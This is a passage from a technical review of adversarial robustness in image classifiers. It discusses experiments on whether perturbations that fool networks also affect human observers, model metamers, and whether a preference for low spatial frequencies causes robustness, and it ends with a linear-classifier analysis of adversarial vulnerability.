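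The comparison between datasets is weak evidence against a purely high-frequency signal. Retraining worked better on Restricted ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and perturbations of standard ImageNet models have relatively less fine detail on the pixel grid. But the two datasets also differ in image size and in how easy their classes are to tell apart. A direct test would split the perturbations into frequency bands before relabelling the images, and compare how well new networks learn from each band.

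## Experiments with human observers

Controlled experiments can test whether people and robust models rely on the same features. Observers classify images without knowing which model produced them, and researchers compare their answers with a network's.

### Which frequencies people use

A perturbation can influence people only if their eyes can detect it. Vision scientists measure this with contrast sensitivity, which is 1 divided by the lowest contrast at which a person can see a striped pattern. It depends on the number of cycles, or pairs of light and dark stripes, per degree of visual angle. A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Sensitivity is highest at a few cycles per degree and lower for coarser and finer patterns. Beyond about 50 or 60 cycles per degree, people see only an even grey. If a 224-pixel image spans 6 degrees, its finest stripes have about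 19 cycles per degree, so people can see them, but only at a higher contrast than stripes with a few cycles per degree.

People use only some of the spatial frequencies they can see to recognise objects. To identify which ones, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used critical band masking. The experimenter adds noise to one band of frequencies at a time and measures how strong the noise must be to prevent recognition. If weak noise is enough, the observer must rely heavily on that band.

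Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and knife. The photographs were grey-scale, with their contrast reduced to 20%, and people had unlimited time to answer. The noise had one of four strengths and covered one of seven bands, each an octave wide. Photographs hold about the same energy in every octave, so noise of a given strength drowned out a similar share of the picture in each band. For each observer, Subramanian and colleagues found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50% in each band and fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. The width of the curve is

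bandwidth in octaves = log₂(f_high / f_low),

where f_low and f_high are the frequencies at which the curve falls to half its peak.

The human channel was 1.00 octave wide and peaked at 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier experiments had found a similarly narrow channel for recognising letters. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Subramanian and colleagues describe them as two to four times as wide as the human channel, although the widest was almost six times as wide. The networks therefore failed on noise at high and low frequencies that did not affect people. The human bandwidth is less precise than it looks, because the noise bands were an octave wide and could hardly have revealed a narrower channel.

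The human channel lies in the middle of the available frequency range, since 28 to 56 cycles across a 224-pixel image is 0.125 to 0.25 cycles per pixel. Perturbations of standard ImageNet models often have much of their energy there too, so a difference in frequency band doesn't fully explain why people ignore them. People can evidently use lower frequencies when they have to, because they can still recognise the object in a CIFAR-10 image, which contains nothing above 16 cycles along a row.

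Adversarial training made the networks less like people in this respect. Subramanian and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained with ten ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 5. The channel generally widened as robustness increased, although the network with a budget of 1 had the widest. This fits the heat maps of Yin and colleagues, in which adversarial training increased errors at the lowest frequencies. It is also compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that robust models rely on low frequencies, because the networks' channels are centred there.

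Subramanian and colleagues also measured shape bias, the share of images that an observer classifies by shape when shape and texture indicate different objects. People choose the shape almost every time, and networks with narrower channels chose it more often than networks with wider ones. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that a narrower channel could also make networks more robust, but among their adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones had wider channels. Only training networks to use a narrower band can settle whether it makes them more robust.

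These results complicate the claim that robust models see as people do. A robust model's gradients may look like parts of an object even though coarse noise that people ignore disrupts its answers. Reznik and colleagues likewise conclude that adversarial robustness does not imply that a model categorizes as people do.

### Brief displays of perturbed images

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether perturbations made for networks could affect people who saw an image only briefly. They showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns that interrupted further visual processing. Participants had to choose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, enough for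 people to notice.

Elsayed and colleagues designed the perturbations to affect people as well as networks. They optimised each one against ten convolutional networks at once, with a layer in front of the networks to imitate the blurring of peripheral vision. As a control, they flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which preserves its size and energy at each spatial frequency. The original perturbations fooled two other networks 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

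The unflipped perturbations made people less accurate than the flipped ones did. This was true for 22 of 35 participants with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with the vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) later reported, apparently from the same data, that the error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with the unflipped perturbations (95% confidence interval).

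In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, participants saw an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and had to answer "cat" or "dog". Participants chose the perturbation's target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The perturbations therefore carried some information about the target and did not merely make the picture harder to recognise.

People with no time limit were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which need time to act, may protect people. They also consider the possibility that people with plenty of time might still be vulnerable, but to perturbations that these networks cannot produce. Veerabadran and colleagues found a small effect even without a time limit, with an error rate of 13.5% for cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% for the control. They accept that some of the original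 effect may come from the perturbation covering important parts of the animal.

### Guessing a network's label

People may be able to guess what a network answered without being fooled themselves. Zhou and Firestone tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), which reports eight experiments, most with about 200 online participants. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. In one experiment, they instead asked what the picture showed.

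Five of the eight experiments used "fooling images", which are patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as an object. The other three used altered digits, photographs with a small patch of visible noise, and computer models of objects with misleading textures. None of the pictures had the usual kind of adversarial perturbation, a faint change spread over a whole photograph.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants (between 81% and 98%) who matched the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often participants matched the network on average.

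| Pictures and choices | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, say what the picture shows | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static: match a label to one of eight pictures | 29.0% | 12.5% |
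| Altered digits: nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch: two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured objects: two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels, about 90% of participants counted as agreeing with the network, because two matches in 48 pictures were enough. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing by the same rule. But all 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on fewer than half the pictures.

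Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were using superficial clues. One picture contained a bright orange curve, which a network labelled "volcano" with over 99% confidence. They offered participants "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, since these can also have such a shape. Across ten pictures with alternatives chosen this way, participants picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. A second group, given random alternatives, picked it 49.8% of the time. The network's label came from 1,000 classes, including all the alternatives.

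Dujmović and colleagues made noise-like images with a gradient-based attack, showed participants three at a time, and asked them to pick the one that matched a given class. Agreement with the networks did not exceed chance for any image. Even when ten networks confidently gave a picture the same label, people chose that label slightly less often than guessing would predict if the alternatives were well matched.

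Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this result. They doubted that people could identify the target of a faint perturbation spread over every pixel, and suggested that this may be due to the limits of the eye and the screen rather than the way people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that acuity cannot be the main explanation, because networks are also fooled by changes of colour or pose, which are easy to see. This is a good objection to acuity as a general explanation of networks' errors, but acuity may still explain why people miss perturbations of one or two brightness steps.

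Zhou and Firestone also distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. An image classifier cannot express this difference because it must always choose a label, and the participants in these experiments could not express it either. Their choices show that some pictures share visible features with the objects named by the network's labels, but not that people mistook the pictures for those objects.

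### Small perturbations without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues returned to perturbed photographs and used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255, close to those in ordinary attacks. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class. They could not choose based on the object, because both versions showed the same one. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments.

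In one experiment, the photograph already showed the class in question, and the perturbations made it more or less typical of that class for a group of networks. Another compared a photograph perturbed towards a new class with the same photograph carrying the mirror image of that perturbation. The most informative experiment compared two versions of a photograph, each perturbed towards a different class that the photograph did not show. For example, participants might see two pictures of an omelette and say which looked more like a cat. The experimenters asked about each class in turn, so a general preference for the clearer picture could not explain the results.

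In all three experiments, people chose the version that the networks favoured slightly more often than chance. Averaged over the four budgets, the 95% confidence interval for this preference was 3 to 5 percentage points above 50% in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points above in the other two. With two different target classes and a budget of 2/255, people's choices matched the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the perturbations.

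Perturbations made for standard models can influence people, but the effect is far too small to say that people are fooled. People made few errors even at 16/255 when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single images. The experiments used perturbations made for groups of networks, which favours patterns that the networks share, so a perturbation made for one network might have less effect on people.

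Some networks' perturbations influenced people more than others'. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional model with one based on self-attention, the mechanism in vision transformers that relates distant parts of an image. When people saw both models' perturbations side by side, they judged the self-attention version closer to the target class about 61% of the time. Those perturbations contained stronger edges, which often followed edges in the photograph. But across individual pairs, edge strength correlated only weakly with people's choices (0.16), so it explains little of the variation between pairs.

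Averaging over networks can make the perturbation itself recognisable. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* describes a test in which the experimenters averaged the perturbation for each of 200 ImageNet photographs over 270 networks and ten noisy copies of the photograph. People saw only the magnified perturbations and chose among 20 classes. They named the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The experimenters did not test people on perturbations from a single network, but a VGG-16 network classified those no better than chance.

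The correct answer in this test was the object in the original photograph, because the attacks had no target class. The averaged perturbations often looked like a negative of that object, and adding a negative to the picture reduces the object's contrast. The perturbations therefore show that standard networks respond to visible parts of an object, but they don't show that perturbations depict the class the network wrongly predicts.

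### Perturbations made with robust models

Perturbations made with robust models have a much larger effect on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) asked 119 online participants to sort pictures into nine animal categories, such as dog, bird and crab. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern afterwards to interrupt processing. The researchers made the perturbations with PGD on standard or adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks.

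The main comparison used an ℓ2 budget of 30 on 224-pixel images, an average change of about 20/255 per colour value. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people can still recognise objects reliably after random changes of size 30. When the perturbations were made with a network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbation aimed at a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size made with a standard network had almost no effect.

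The size of the change cannot explain this difference. Blending in a picture of the target category at the same budget did not increase the number of people who chose that category, so moving the image towards another photograph is not enough either. Networks adversarially trained at budgets of 3 and 10 worked well, and those trained at 3 needed the smallest perturbations. A network trained at a budget of 1 was much less effective.

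Perturbations had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as they affected a second robust network. They also far exceeded ordinary attack budgets. Even with the most effective network, people chose the target category only about 10% of the time at a budget of 9, three times the training budget.

The effect changed little when viewing time increased from 100 to 800 milliseconds. This supports the second explanation that Elsayed and colleagues considered, that people can be vulnerable even with more time, but to perturbations that standard networks do not produce. However, 800 milliseconds is much shorter than the unlimited viewing time in the experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues.

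Whether these participants were fooled is debatable. If a perturbation adds a recognisable bird to a photograph of a dog, "bird" may be a fair answer. Researchers normally settle what a picture shows by asking people, but this doesn't work when the perturbation changes people's answers. Participants also had to choose from nine fixed options, so an answer based on a faint resemblance counts as a full change of category. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target 70% of the time, although for some categories the pictures often weren't convincing.

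*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) looked for the same contrast in models of the brain, using brain scans to study regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. It reports that small perturbations moved the predicted responses in brain-like directions when the model was built on a robust network, but not when it was built on a standard one. Most of the perturbations were too small for people to see. The result concerns only the models' predictions, because the effect of such perturbations on real brain responses is unknown.

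### Model metamers

Adversarial perturbations change a network's answer but not a person's. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues looked for the opposite, changes that a network ignores but people do not. They started from white noise and adjusted it until its activations at a chosen layer closely matched those of a photograph. The resulting image, called a "model metamer", produces nearly the same activations as the photograph at that layer and all later ones. The procedure resembles the inversions of Engstrom and colleagues, but Feather and colleagues tested the images on people.

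Twenty-two people sorted metamers from five standard networks into 16 categories, and 21 people did the same for five networks trained on larger datasets. Both groups recognised metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell for later layers and was near chance for the last ones. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, although the networks classified them as accurately as the original photographs. The same problem appeared in networks trained without labels and in speech-recognition networks.

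Changes to the training or architecture made the metamers easier to recognise, but in every model, metamers from late layers remained much harder to recognise than natural images. A model's vulnerability to adversarial attack did not fully predict how recognisable its metamers were. A network can therefore become more robust to small changes while still treating a photograph and an image people cannot recognise as equivalent.

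Other networks also had trouble recognising the metamers that people found hard to recognise. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network learns to ignore some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. These peculiarities resemble the network-specific noise that averaging removes from perturbations.

### The ceiling on robust accuracy

If attacks on robust models change what people see, some of these models' errors may not be errors. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined this on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Their best model scored 73.7% under AutoAttack, higher than any earlier model. It misclassified 2,629 attacked images, which three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then classified.

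The three people labelled an average of about 64% of these images correctly. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, so the attack made the images harder for people too. But this also implies that they misread between 11% and 15% of the unaltered images, which are only 32 pixels wide, so the attack probably didn't cause all of their errors on the altered ones.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label or one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the model, often because the picture seemed to show a different object. The others showed no clear object. So a perturbation within the ordinary budget can visibly change an image's category, at least with small images and a strongly robust model.

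Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that people are affected because the attacks may act on frequencies that people use, and they cite the channel measurements of Subramanian and colleagues. But those measurements came from 224-pixel images, and the human channel they found, 28 to 56 cycles per image, is too fine for a row of a CIFAR-10 image to hold. The explanation may still be right, but the channel would need to be measured separately for such small images.

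Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human performance on the whole test at 90.5%. They assume that people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the model got right, and add the average number that people got right among the rest:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.5%.

This is close to the limit they predict for larger models with unlimited training data, also about 90%. But the human figure is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense, because nobody optimised the perturbations against people, which would probably make them do worse. The estimate also rests on only three raters, who knew the purpose of the study.

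Removing the 727 invalid images raises the model's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate from 90.5% to 96.5%. The model's score was bound to rise because it had got every removed image wrong. It still scores well below people, so invalid images account for only part of the gap.

The invalid images limit what a perfect score would mean. A model counts as robust on an image only if it keeps the original label for every perturbation within the budget, including those that make the image invalid. A model that scored above 92.7% would therefore have to give the original label to at least some of the 727 images that the raters could not reliably recognise. Attacks on other models might produce more such images, which would lower this threshold.

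## Training networks to prefer low frequencies

Attacks on robust models produce smoother perturbations than attacks on standard ones, but this correlation doesn't show what causes the robustness. A model might be robust because it relies on low frequencies, or adversarial training or some other process might make it robust and produce the low-frequency preference as a by-product. To find out, researchers change a network's frequency preference directly and check whether its robustness changes too.

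### Networks guided by mouse and monkey brains

Li and colleagues make the main case for a causal role. They began with two networks that had learned to imitate activity in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual signals. A ResNet-18 learned to classify grey-scale CIFAR-10 images and to represent pairs of images similarly if they produced similar activity in mouse V1. A VGG-19 learned to classify grey-scale TinyImageNet images and to predict the responses of neurons in monkey V1.

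They compared the frequencies of the perturbations that fooled these networks, but a perturbation's spectrum doesn't show which frequencies a network uses to recognise an intact object. They therefore also tested the networks on hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of a picture A with the high frequencies of a picture B from another class:

Ĥ(f) = Â(f) if ‖f‖ ≤ f_mix, and B̂(f) otherwise.

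When f_mix is very low, nearly all of the image's content comes from B, and the network assigns B's label. As f_mix rises, the label changes to A's. The reversal frequency is the value of f_mix at which the two labels are equally probable. A network with a low reversal frequency needs only the coarse content of A to assign A's label.

| Network | Average smallest perturbation that fools it | Half-power frequency (cycles per pixel) | Reversal frequency (cycles per pixel) |
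|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet | 1.34/255 | 0.442 | 0.264 |
| Mouse-guided ResNet | 3.09/255 | 0.316 | 0.186 |
| Standard VGG | 1.93/255 | 0.316 | 0.213 |
| Monkey-guided VGG | 2.64/255 | 0.306 | 0.188 |

Mouse guidance more than doubled the size of the perturbation an attacker needed and considerably lowered both frequency measures. Monkey guidance had a smaller effect on robustness and the reversal frequency, and barely changed the half-power frequency. Li and colleagues link this difference to the animals' eyesight. At the image sizes used in the recordings, neurons in mouse V1 prefer about 2.7 cycles per image and those in monkey V1 about 16.3. The researchers also suggest that monkey V1 encodes some robust features that are not low-frequency. If so, a low-frequency preference cannot account for all of the monkey-guided network's robustness.

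The gains are also small by the standards of adversarial training. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about three standard deviations above the average perturbation size needed to fool the mouse-guided network, so an attacker with that budget would fool it on nearly every image. Brain guidance can also change many properties of a network at once, so these comparisons cannot show that the frequency preference caused the improvement.

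In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) tested whether robust networks resemble the brain. They showed ImageNet networks small striped patches and recorded which spatial frequency activated each unit most strongly. They scored how closely the distribution of preferred frequencies matched that of neurons in macaque V1. Adversarial training raised the score from 0.763 to 0.817 for a ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 for a ResNet-18. The standard deviation between repeated measurements was 0.03 to 0.04.

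Across 40 networks, the score correlated with accuracy under attack at 0.544, so it accounts for about 30% of the variation. The robust networks had more units that preferred about 3 cycles per degree. This is about 19 cycles per image at the viewing angle Kong and colleagues assumed, which is a middle frequency on ImageNet. Many units in both kinds of network still preferred the finest stripes. In the two direct comparisons, adversarial training produced the change in preferred frequencies, so the results fit equally well whether that change causes robustness or is a by-product of the training.

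### Networks with a built-in blur

Li and colleagues tested the causal claim more directly by putting a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18 and training the network on colour CIFAR-10 images. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using Gaussian weights with a standard deviation σ of 1.5 pixels. This multiplies the strength of a wave with frequency f, in cycles per pixel, by

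exp(−2π²σ²f²).

On a CIFAR-10 image, the blur halves a wave with 4 cycles across the picture and leaves only 6% of a wave with 8 cycles. Li and colleagues also trained a network that received only each image's components along the 512 directions, out of 3,072, in which the training images varied most. Both networks scored about 90% on clean images, and Li and colleagues describe them as about as robust as the other robust models they examined.

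The attacks took the blur into account, because the gradients passed back through it to the original image. The result is still compatible with the failure of filters as defences. A low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10 may get through the blur but need a larger perturbation than an unrestricted attack on a standard network. Li and colleagues measured this increase, which can be substantial even if the network fails at the usual perturbation limit.

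The experiment shows that removing high frequencies can make a CIFAR-10 network harder to fool, but not that other robust networks work the same way. The blur weakens every fine-grained perturbation before it reaches the network, so the successful perturbations are bound to be smoother. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, also point out that such a layer changes the gradients used in both training and attacks. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a frequency preference from the layer's other effects.

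The relation between reversal frequency and accuracy on corrupted images was weaker for larger images. On CIFAR-10, most of the models that Li and colleagues tested followed the same relation as a series of blurred networks, apart from models trained specifically to withstand image corruptions. On ImageNet, the models departed further from this relation. Li and colleagues conclude that a simple division into low and high frequencies works less well for larger images, perhaps because some robust features are not entirely low-frequency.

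Other researchers blur images only during training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a curriculum based on how human vision matures from infancy, and reports greater resilience to image corruptions and adversarial attacks. But the curriculum varies sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour together, so blur may not be responsible for the gain. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) separates some of these factors and reports that a blurry-to-sharp curriculum by itself improves robustness to corruptions, which is different from robustness to adversarial attacks.

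### Training on scrambled images

The strongest evidence against a simple causal role for low-frequency preference comes from networks guided by human brain scans. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks to classify ImageNet photographs while also matching predicted activity in one of seven regions along the ventral visual stream, the pathway people use to recognise objects. Networks guided by later regions were generally more robust, and the regions ranked in the same order under AutoAttack. Control networks trained to match activity predicted for the wrong images were about as vulnerable as networks with no guidance.

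Shao, Ren and colleagues then measured the spectra of perturbations against the seven guided networks and four control networks. Perturbations against the more robust networks had a larger share of their energy in the human channel, the octave from 28 to 56 cycles per image that Subramanian and colleagues identified by adding noise to photographs. The rank correlation between this share and robustness was 0.98. The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, but negative for the octaves from 7 to 14 cycles (−0.67) and from 56 to 112 cycles (−0.81). So even among these networks, robustness did not simply increase as the perturbations moved to lower frequencies.

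A rank correlation compares only the order of the networks, so even a tiny change in the spectrum can produce a value as high as 0.98. Robustness also rose fairly steadily along the visual pathway, so any other property that did the same would correlate strongly with robustness, whether or not it affected it.

Shao, Ren and colleagues therefore trained new networks to favour particular frequency bands. They did this by phase scrambling, which randomly shifts some of the waves in an image but keeps the strength of every wave the same. If φ is a wave's original phase, or position, and φᵣ is a random one, the new phase is

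φ′ = angle of [ M·exp(iφ) + (1 − M)·exp(iφᵣ) ].

The mask M is 1 for frequencies that stay intact and 0 for those that are fully scrambled, with values in between at the edges of the band. Scrambling a band destroys the shapes in it. In most conditions, the experimenters scrambled 30% or 50% of the training images and kept the correct labels, which encouraged the network to rely on the intact band. They tested the networks on unscrambled photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, using PGD with seven ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, averaged over five networks per condition.

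Training for the human channel shifted the perturbations towards that channel, as intended, but made the networks markedly less robust. Scrambling more of the images reduced robustness further. Training for low frequencies left robustness about the same or raised it slightly. When some images preserved the human channel and others preserved frequencies below 3.5 cycles, the networks were again less robust than the standard ones.

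The low-frequency networks also gained little robustness given how much their spectra changed. To compare them fairly with the brain-guided networks, Shao, Ren and colleagues trained another set using nearly the same procedure. Those trained to favour frequencies below 3.5 cycles shifted about twice as far towards low frequencies as the brain-guided networks, but were no more robust than any of them. Training with a mixture of narrow and wide low-frequency masks produced a shift up to four times as large, but the resulting networks were only as robust as the one guided by the lateral-occipital region, whose shift was minimal. If a low-frequency preference were the main cause of the brain-guided networks' robustness, the larger shifts should have produced larger gains.

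Low frequencies still play some role. Scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced robustness more than scrambling only the human channel did. However, a network that loses one band can rely more on the others, including the highest, so part of the drop in robustness may come from that shift.

Shao, Ren and colleagues suggest that frequency training teaches a network which frequencies to use but not what information to extract from them. To test this, they compared how the networks and one person's brain represented 1,000 photographs, using the distances between every pair of representations. Most of the frequency-trained networks were about as similar to the brain as standard networks. The strong low-frequency mixture slightly increased similarity to early and intermediate visual areas, but similarity remained far below what brain guidance produced.

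Phase scrambling is an imperfect test because it keeps the strength of every wave, so a network can still learn from any class information in those strengths, such as how much fine texture an animal's fur has. Shao, Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a frequency preference might improve robustness only if it is built into the network's architecture, as in the blurred networks. They avoided fixed blurring because of its effect on gradients, so their experiments can't rule this out.

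### Costs in fog and low contrast

The trade-off between noise and fog also appears in networks that favour low frequencies without adversarial training. Yin and colleagues tested networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images after adversarial training, training on images with added random noise, or training behind a low-pass filter that kept only the lowest 15 by 15 frequencies. The table gives average accuracy over five levels of corruption severity.

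| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3% | 67.7% | 56.8% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Added noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 80.5% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| Low-pass filter | 92.4% | 74.5% | 87.7% | 81.9% | 69.2% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 78.3% | 76.2% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

All three methods that favour low frequencies improved accuracy under noise and glass blur, which mostly affect fine detail, and reduced it under fog and low contrast. The low-pass filter is the most informative case because it reduces high frequencies without adding noise or adversarial examples to the training. It produced the same pattern, so a preference for low frequencies probably causes part of this trade-off. This doesn't show that the preference also causes adversarial robustness, because corruptions, unlike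 adversarial perturbations, aren't chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses.

The losses can be avoided. AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations chosen to improve accuracy on clean images, gave better results than standard training on all four corruptions in the table. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes, so the improvement under low contrast did not come from training on similar images.

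Training on low-frequency noise did not fix the problem with fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the spectrum of fog, and it did worse than the standard network at every severity of fog. Even in the lightest fog, it scored 90.9%, compared with 96.1% for the standard network. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because most of the energy in photographs is at low frequencies.

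### Adversarial training within one band

Maiya and colleagues dispute a more general version of this result, that training on low-frequency perturbations doesn't make a network robust to them. They ran adversarial training with the attacker restricted to part of the spectrum, using four broad bands and then 64 narrower ones. On CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, networks resisted attacks in the band they were trained on, including the low-frequency bands. Training against middle or high frequencies also protected against a wider range of other bands than training against low frequencies did.

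The two sets of results are more compatible than Maiya and colleagues imply. Training on fog-like noise made the network less sensitive to individual low-frequency waves but not to fog, which differs in structure from the noise used in training. Maiya and colleagues, by contrast, trained and tested their networks on the same kind of perturbation.

They also varied the balance between low and high frequencies during adversarial training. At each step, the perturbation was

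δ = λ·α·sign(g_low) + (1 − λ)·α·sign(g_high),

where g_low and g_high are the low- and high-frequency parts of the gradient, α is the step size and λ is the weight on low frequencies. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, a larger λ generally increased robustness and reduced clean accuracy, although on ImageNet robustness fell steeply at λ = 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then dropped sharply, which suggests that a CIFAR-10 network also needs training against high-frequency perturbations.

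On the two larger datasets, training mainly against low-frequency perturbations worked better than training against high-frequency ones, so a robust network there also has to become less sensitive to many smooth patterns. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that robust networks simply ignore fine detail, because training against high-frequency perturbations should then be enough. A robust network can still use other smooth patterns to recognise objects, and a spectrum does not distinguish these from the ones it has become less sensitive to.

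### Why the results differ

The experiments that support a causal role used mostly small images, while the strongest evidence against it comes from 224-pixel ImageNet photographs. The difference in datasets matters because the perturbations that fool standard CIFAR-10 models are finer-grained, relative to the pixel grid, than those that fool standard ImageNet models. A blur therefore removes more of what an attacker would normally use on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

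The same blur also removes coarser detail from a small image than from a large one. Shao, Ren and colleagues included a mask that copied Li and colleagues' Gaussian blur, with σ = 1.5 pixels. On a 224-pixel image, this blur halves the amplitude of waves with 28 cycles across the picture, compared with 4 cycles on CIFAR-10. Matching the CIFAR-10 blur relative to the size of the object would take a σ of 10.5 pixels. The two low-frequency conditions that most improved robustness were the mixture, which included masks with σ up to 8 pixels, and the mask that kept only frequencies below 3.5 cycles. The weak effect of the copied mask is therefore little evidence about the original CIFAR-10 result, but even the more extreme conditions gave only modest gains.

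The measures of robustness also differ. Li and colleagues recorded the smallest perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label, while Shao, Ren and colleagues recorded accuracy at fixed perturbation budgets. A network whose average smallest perturbation rises from 1/255 to 3/255 improves greatly by the first measure but may still have close to zero accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

A preference for low frequencies therefore seems to be a partial cause of robustness, with its clearest effect on small images and small perturbations. It cannot be the main cause in the networks guided by human brain scans, because shifting networks much further towards low frequencies made them no more robust than the guidance did. Its role in adversarially trained networks is less certain, since neither group isolated its effect there. The results of Maiya and colleagues suggest that, at least on larger images,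 these networks also become robust by learning which low-frequency patterns to ignore.

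## A linear model of why fine detail gets large weights

These experiments don't explain why ordinary training makes networks sensitive to faint, fine-grained patterns. A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, is simple enough that we can work out exactly when such patterns get large weights.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a classifier that computes w · x, where x is an image with n pixel values and w holds the weights. If an attacker may move every pixel by ε, the most damaging change is ε times the sign of each weight. With m as the average size of a weight, it shifts the score by

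w · ε sign(w) = ε Σ |wᵢ| = εmn.

The change to each pixel stays tiny, but the total effect grows with the number of pixels. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their typical effect is only εm√n if the weights are similar in size. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the attack therefore has about 55 times the effect of random noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. A perturbation with ε at a quarter of the brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation followed the signs of the weights, and people could not readily see how it related to 3s and 7s. Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography" because the classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights even when much stronger patterns are present.

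A classifier's vulnerability depends on how the class information is distributed across the pixels, not just on how many pixels there are. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) compares two artificial datasets that are equally easy to classify without an attack. In one, the difference between the classes is spread thinly over all the pixels, and in the other it is concentrated in a single pixel. A small ℓ∞ perturbation can erase the spread-out difference, so that no classifier can do better than guessing, but it barely affects the concentrated one.

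### The most accurate weights

Suppose there are two equally common classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The images of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, which describes how much images of the same class vary in each direction. The classifier's accuracy is then

Φ( w · μ / √(wᵀΣw) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The numerator is the average score in favour of the correct class, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the score. Setting the derivative of the ratio to zero shows that Σw must be proportional to μ, so the best weights are

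w = Σ⁻¹μ.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the model's answers. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation to x that flips an answer goes straight to the boundary, where w · x = 0. It points along w or directly against it, so it has the same spectrum as the weights, up to scale.

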